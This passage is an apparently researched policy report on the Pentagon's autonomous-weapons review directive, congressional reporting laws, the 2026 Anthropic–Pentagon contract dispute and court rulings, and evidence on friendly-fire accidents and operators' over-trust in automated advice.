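A waiver removes the senior officials' check that all this has happened. Responsibility then rests mainly with the service that wants the weapon, although the Pentagon's operational testing office keeps its role in the programs it oversees. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, including how long it expects the waiver to last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

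### One drone in three versions

Suppose the Pentagon wants a small drone that circles over an area and looks for vehicles. The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether such a weapon needs the senior review. A yes to any of its four questions sends the weapon on to ordinary procurement:

- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous one?
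- Is it a supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend a crewed platform or staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it a supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment?

In one version, the drone's software spots vehicles and marks them on a screen, and the drone attacks only the particular trucks a soldier chooses. This drone is semi-autonomous, so the answer to the first question is yes and it needs no senior review. It would need review if it also had a setting for choosing trucks by itself and the Army intended to use that setting, even occasionally, unless that use fitted another exemption.

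In another version, the drone circles near a crewed destroyer to defend it against uncrewed boats packed with explosives. When a dozen of them race toward the ship, the drone attacks without waiting for permission, while a sailor monitors it and can call it off. The answer to the second question is yes, so this drone also needs no senior review. But if the Navy wanted to send it up the coast to destroy boats tied up in a harbor, it would need the review, because it would no longer be intercepting an attack on the ship.

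In the last version, the drone finds and attacks its target on its own. A soldier launches it toward a valley, and its image-recognition software checks one vehicle after another until it finds a particular model of enemy tank, which the drone then attacks. In Schneider's March 2026 interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said engineers could now build such a weapon. The answer to all four questions is no, so the drone needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. If the officials refuse, the department may not develop or field it.

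The reviewers would want to know how far and how long the drone can search, how often it mistakes a bus or a tractor for a tank, and whether plywood decoys fool it. If they approved it for attacking tanks in open desert and the Army later wanted it to hunt pickup trucks in a city, it would almost certainly need both approvals again, because the targets and surroundings would be very different. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary could waive the review, though the flowchart does not show this option.

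### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review." According to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), the Army had recently prompted headlines about "AI-powered killing machines" by clumsily introducing its ATLAS targeting software.

As Breaking Defense later pointed out, the spokesperson's wording could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did. The first is more likely. The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons, and CSIS wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to get such a weapon through the review.

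The Pentagon became less open after it reissued the directive. At the January 2023 briefing for campaigners, an official said that the department was constantly discussing which weapons the directive covered, but would not comment on individual ones. That August, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, a senior Pentagon autonomy expert told a reporter that the department had started the new review process but that the details were classified. The remark suggests that at least one review was under way, although the expert may only have meant that the working group had started work. In September a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon, without explaining why.

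Other reporters had no more success. In 2023, the Pentagon was planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 under a program called Replicator. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Officials were still "tight-lipped" in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In June 2026, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it had reviewed.

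The department's yearly report to Congress now has to list the weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver, and those they are still reviewing. AGORA notes that part of the report may go in a classified annex, so the public may not see the names.

### Does the review stop too much or too little?

Some experts worry that the review keeps useful weapons from the troops. In 2022, CSIS called the review "incredibly rigorous" and said the lack of applicants was perhaps the strongest proof of that. But the lack of applicants is weak evidence, because the services may have had no weapon that was ready for review, or none that needed it.

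There is better evidence that misunderstandings held people back. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said policy required a human in the loop. CSIS pointed out that the directive explicitly exempted some of the uses he thought it banned. An officer who believed this might give up on a weapon that did not need the review.

Horowitz also blames such misreadings for holding the military back. He describes the review as a simple checklist based on rules that every weapon already has to meet, but he is defending his own office's work. Even a short checklist can take a lot of effort to complete. CSIS counted 11 requirements in the 2012 version and expected each to require considerable evidence.

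Delay is a more serious concern for weapons that use machine learning. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, argue that the senior review faces the most time pressure. Forces in combat benefit from retraining their AI on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even small changes to the training data can alter the AI's behavior in ways that are hard to understand, so testers cannot assume that the new version is as safe as the old one.

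If Wood and Hamilton are right, abolishing the senior review would not solve much of the problem, because the testing would remain. They would instead place legal and operational advisers inside the companies that want them, so that developers learn of problems while they are still cheap to fix. They criticize reviews that begin only when a weapon is ready to deploy. The senior review already has an earlier stage, before formal development, but much can change between the two approvals.

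Other critics think the review lets too much through. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said of the 2023 text, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light."

The exemptions cover the autonomous weapons that the United States is best known for using. Horowitz confirms that the Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, does not need the review because it is defensive. The military has decades of experience with weapons like this, and even Human Rights Watch accepts that an exemption for this kind of defense may be legitimate. The newer exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify because it could cover many more situations, and the military has much less experience with them.

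A lethal weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own can skip the review only if an earlier approval covers it or it receives a waiver. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether it has ever approved, delayed or rejected such a weapon in a review. In the March 2026 interview, Horowitz said it was hard to imagine an autonomous weapon powered by a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, getting through the review.

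## 2023 to May 2026: reporting laws, faster adoption and the Anthropic dispute

Congress added a reporting requirement on Directive 3000.09 to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, three years in a row to try to learn what the Pentagon would not tell reporters. The Congressional Research Service lists all three provisions.

| Law | Provision | What the defense committees must receive | When |
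|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA | Section 251 | A description of any change to the directive and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA | Section 1066 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 31 December 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Section 1061 | A written notice of any waiver, covering the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

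None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to ask permission before it changes the directive or waives a review. The waiver notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Members of Congress can therefore discuss the notice more easily, but the Pentagon does not have to publish it.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that Section 1061 doesn't require the Pentagon to tell the committees if a waiver lasts longer than it expected. A waiver granted for a six-month emergency could run for years, and it might not appear in later yearly reports either. They suggest requiring an update whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

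Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 law also orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, including whether they comply with its ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. Congress did not set a minimum level of performance, and a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A model that a small unit used for a dangerous purpose could fall below that threshold.

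### The push for speed

While Congress was asking for more information, the Pentagon was trying to buy autonomous systems faster. In August 2023, seven months after she signed the new directive, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed vehicles by 2026. She wanted them to be "small, smart, cheap, and many," so the United States could keep pace with China.

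Self-flying attack drones don't need senior review if an operator picks each target, but one person can't closely direct hundreds of them at once. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used swarms. They also expected Replicator to force earlier decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, said the Pentagon's AI at the time mostly helped people do their jobs and none of it was "running around on its own."

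Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth went further on 9 January 2026, when he issued a memorandum on AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force in every part of the department. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. They contrast that claim with Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which directs the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of better security.

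Hegseth also introduced a requirement that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This instruction appeared in a section of the memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

"Any lawful use" covers more than the directive allows, because the directive's human-judgment standard is policy, not law. The directive would still bind the military, but a company that had agreed to the new clause would have no say if the Pentagon later loosened the directive.

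### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see what the military asked Claude to do, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

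In the fall of 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The under secretary also has one of the three votes on whether the Pentagon may begin developing an autonomous weapon that needs senior review.

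Anthropic objected to surveillance partly on legal grounds, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was about reliability. In the statement explaining his refusal, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." But he said that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. He had told Michael in a January email that the limits came from how the models behaved and where they failed, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

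This position was narrower than a call for a ban, since better models could remove the objection. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values." In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Officials could reasonably suspect that the company would still want a say over these uses once its models had become reliable.

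### Who decides what is lawful enough

The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on the military and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

Michael gave a more practical version of this argument in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law required, and that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

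A commander who has to call a software company during a battle has a real problem. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could avoid this problem by buying a different model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

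The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Anthropic mainly argued that the technology did not yet work well enough, and the Pentagon that the government should decide, so they could both be right. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing, so the Pentagon would have had to confirm that a weapon built on Claude was reliable, whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic's ban would have mattered most if the Pentagon tested the weapon badly or lowered its standards.

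The ban also did not stop anything the military was known to be doing. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that the Pentagon was "not publicly known" to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, within an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon discloses little about such weapons, so a secret program is possible, but Horowitz's doubt that a weapon run by a large language model could pass the senior review makes one less likely. Because the autonomous weapons used in battle are not known to run on this kind of AI, their record can only partly test Amodei's claim.

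Existing uses of Claude also caused some mistrust. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's questions about how the Pentagon was using its models reportedly made officials fear that the company would try to restrict them. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

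### The measures against the company

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second would force Anthropic to keep supplying a product that the first treated as a security risk.

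Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This ban would have covered a contractor that used Claude only for work unrelated to defense.

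OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a message to employees that The Information later published.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Negotiations were still going on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael's memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat was dated 2 March.

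The dispute also affected Anthropic's business outside its military contracts. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about continuing to work with it. The company told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. It challenged one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, in a federal district court in California. It challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

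On 26 March, the California court suspended the measures challenged there. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war when the competing harm was financial and fell on one company. The Congressional Research Service wrote that this order undid the California injunction, but the injunction covered separate measures and continued to limit their effects.

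On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also found that the government had not given Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law behind this designation.

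The technical evidence badly weakened the Pentagon's case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Any new version would have to replace the old one completely, and only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested and approved it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings are hard to inspect), which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

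Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she noted that it remained free to choose its suppliers.

On 25 September, however, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes the court's answer on free speech, which was that the designation was a response to Anthropic's rejection of the contract terms and not to what the company had said.

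Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of that definition, although Congress's own words suggested that lawmakers had other kinds of threats in mind.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. If they do, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems but cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But the judges disagree about why the government acted, and a higher court may have to resolve that.

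On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

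Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon or what Directive 3000.09 should require. But the dispute drew many more readers to the little-known directive, as people wanted to know what would limit the military if companies could not. In June, Trump's memorandum addressed both the directive and the terms that AI suppliers may impose.

### AI and the strikes on Iran

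The war with Iran in 2026 drew attention to a different military use of AI. NOTUS reported that Claude helped "orchestrate" 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer than that to check each target, because many could have worked in parallel and some of the planning may have been done long before the attacks.

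The meaning of "orchestrate" is also unclear. According to NOTUS, systems such as Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. That could range from summarizing intelligence reports to proposing a list of buildings to bomb. The report does not show that Claude chose any target by itself or controlled a weapon.

Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike led to closer scrutiny of the military's use of AI, but NOTUS does not report that an AI system selected the school, and outdated data can also mislead human analysts. AI could still make such mistakes more common if it produced targets faster than people could check them, which is the danger of automation bias that Blanchard and Bruun describe.

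Based on the reporting, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 did not cover this use of Claude, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. Claude helped people plan attacks that other equipment carried out. The directive would not cover software that helped put a building on the target list, though it would normally cover a guided missile used in the attack.

Anthropic's two bans did not clearly cover this kind of planning either, as long as people made the final decisions. The law of war, including the duty to verify targets, did apply. A stricter senior review for autonomous weapons would not have added any check on how the military chose those targets.

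## The record by 2026: how autonomous weapons and their operators have performed

Directive 3000.09 relies on realistic testing and trained operators to keep autonomous weapons from attacking the wrong targets. The U.S. Army had already used a similar arrangement with its Patriot air-defense system in 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the weapon to its crews, reports that American Patriot units attacked 11 targets in that war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died.

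### The Patriot accidents of 2003

A Patriot in semi-automatic mode can't fire until an operator authorizes it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and mistakes are easier to make.

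When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on the automatic mode, but the Army then cut crew training and put less experienced people at the controls.

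On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, which was descending toward its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired when they got no reply.

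Almost everything the crew could have used to catch the mistake was missing or wrong, as the British inquiry found in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004):

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
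- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the same.

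After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

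The second accident is more troubling for the policy because commanders had just added a human step to prevent it. A person took that step without understanding that it would launch the missile.

### Was the Patriot reliable?

Two of 11 engagements is 18%, a rate that Hawley's 2007 review calls unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives much more favorable figures. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. They also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

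Both figures are correct, but one measures a pilot's risk per flight and the other measures how likely a warning on an operator's screen is to be true. The second depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are around. A system that caught all nine enemy missiles and misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000 would still produce about ten false alarms over 41,000 flights, so more than half its warnings would be wrong. A weapon can therefore do very well in tests with many enemy targets and still be dangerous in a sky or a city where nearly everything is friendly or civilian.

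The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in which it was used. It recommended giving operators more control and fixing the IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

### Why supervision is hard

Hawley agrees that crews should make the final decisions, but he is much less confident that they can do it well. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over when it fails. The general who asked for his review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A passive observer needs time to work out what is happening, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute.

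Better training could have helped. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not reflect this. Crews practiced routines instead of difficult judgments. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

The Army already required air and missile defense systems to operate under "positive human control," which Hawley compares to the requirement in Directive 3000.09. Nobody clearly defined the term, and he found that the rule had little effect on how the Army developed or used these weapons. Officials felt they could claim to have met it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" could fail in the same way, although the directive's detailed training and testing requirements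 give it more substance.

Holding a person responsible is also difficult. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew the outcome, while the officer had seconds to doubt a system that the Army had taught him to trust.

By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It taught operators to question the system's classifications and trained them on situations like the 2003 accidents. The Air Force had kept the authority to approve Patriot shots, although ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that to be practical. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

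### The same mistake in 2024

On 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. This account comes from the Navy's investigation, as reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

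The Gettysburg's Aegis combat system can fire automatically, but the captain made the decision to fire. The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown," and the team in the command center took them for enemy cruise missiles. IFF had been failing for weeks, and so had Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The crew also thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

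After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us," nearly five minutes passed without the strike group's watch officer ordering a halt. The Navy removed the captain, whose decision it found "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

As in 2003, IFF failed, the crew lacked a good picture of the surrounding air traffic, and people under missile threat misread an ambiguous track. A person on the Gettysburg made the final decision, and the ship still shot down the jet, which suggests that requiring human approval would not be enough by itself.

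The captain was not solely to blame for the accident. The Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis afterward, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that investigations of military accidents often overlook how the Pentagon buys and develops software. One of his cases is the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

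### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Accidents can't reveal how often operators correctly overrule a machine, because those cases rarely get investigated. Experiments can measure this, though under artificial conditions.

The most alarming result comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 people carried out simulated drone strikes. They saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

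When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time, even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes. Their accuracy fell from 72% before the robot disagreed to 54% afterward, slightly better than chance. They were somewhat less willing to change their minds if they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

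Future Army officers did much better in a different experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

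In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the same rounds. This figure is probably misleading, so it is not good evidence that excessive distrust was a far bigger problem than excessive trust. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did count them all, many of the supposed rejections were cases in which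 the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch.

Military training probably explains only part of the difference between the two experiments. In the easier rounds, the cadets could check the AI's advice against the aircraft in front of them. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's advice only against an uncertain memory, and those who gave in to it had been less confident to begin with. The Patriot crew in 2003 was more like Holbrook's participants, because it had a symbol on a screen and no independent way to check it.

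Some knowledge of AI can make people more likely to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so some of these changes were improvements. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice.

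The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). These descriptions made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' results are encouraging for the directive's approach, provided that the testing is good and operators hear about its results.

### Good machines can make bad supervisors

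Experience does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists had the image in front of them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

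Patriot crews had similarly come to trust their system after its apparent success in 1991. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So improving a weapon can make its supervisors worse at catching the mistakes that remain. The weapon and its operator together may still be safer overall, but the Pentagon could not assume that the operator would catch as large a share of the errors as before.

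Warning people that an AI can be wrong gives them only limited protection from its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people classified images made up of dark and light cells. Without AI, they misclassified 4% of one type of image. With an AI that was always wrong about that type, they misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned that it could be wrong. The warning had a clearer benefit in the second phase, when errors on those images fell to 15% for people who had received it and 24% for those who had not.

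People's moral judgments can shift too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, and 28 of those changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. But the result suggests that "human judgment" may depend a lot on the last recommendation a person saw.

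All these studies used scripted advice or simulated AI, so they measured people's behavior and not the quality of any real targeting system. They cannot settle Anthropic's claim that frontier models are too unreliable to power autonomous weapons.

### When automation prevents mistakes

Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Ding argues that flaws in software development contributed to the shootdown. Both accounts can be true, because a system can hold the right information but present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

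The strongest case for letting a weapon fire by itself is still missile defense, as in Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003. Even Hawley, a strong critic of Patriot, accepts that defending against a large missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed, and the people they are defending would be harmed.

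People can also misidentify aircraft when automation plays little part. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. The War Zone's later *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If that is right, a human pilot made the mistake, and a better automatic identification system might have prevented it.

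AI advice can also reduce errors in experiments. In the image-classification study, people working alone misclassified 13% of the images of another type. With correct AI advice, this fell to between 3% and 5%. The reduction was smaller than the increase in errors that wrong advice caused on the other images, but a real system that was usually right could still prevent more errors than it caused.

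These benefits are not guaranteed. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested software that pointed out possible underwater threats. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. When they were tired, their detection held up with the software, but they also became more confident in their false alarms. That is worrying for a military whose members often lack sleep.

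### Speed without error rates

The public evidence on the targeting software that militaries now use most is mainly about speed. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an Army unit of 20 people used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give commanders information that used to take hours or days. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems also combine battlefield data and recommend actions.

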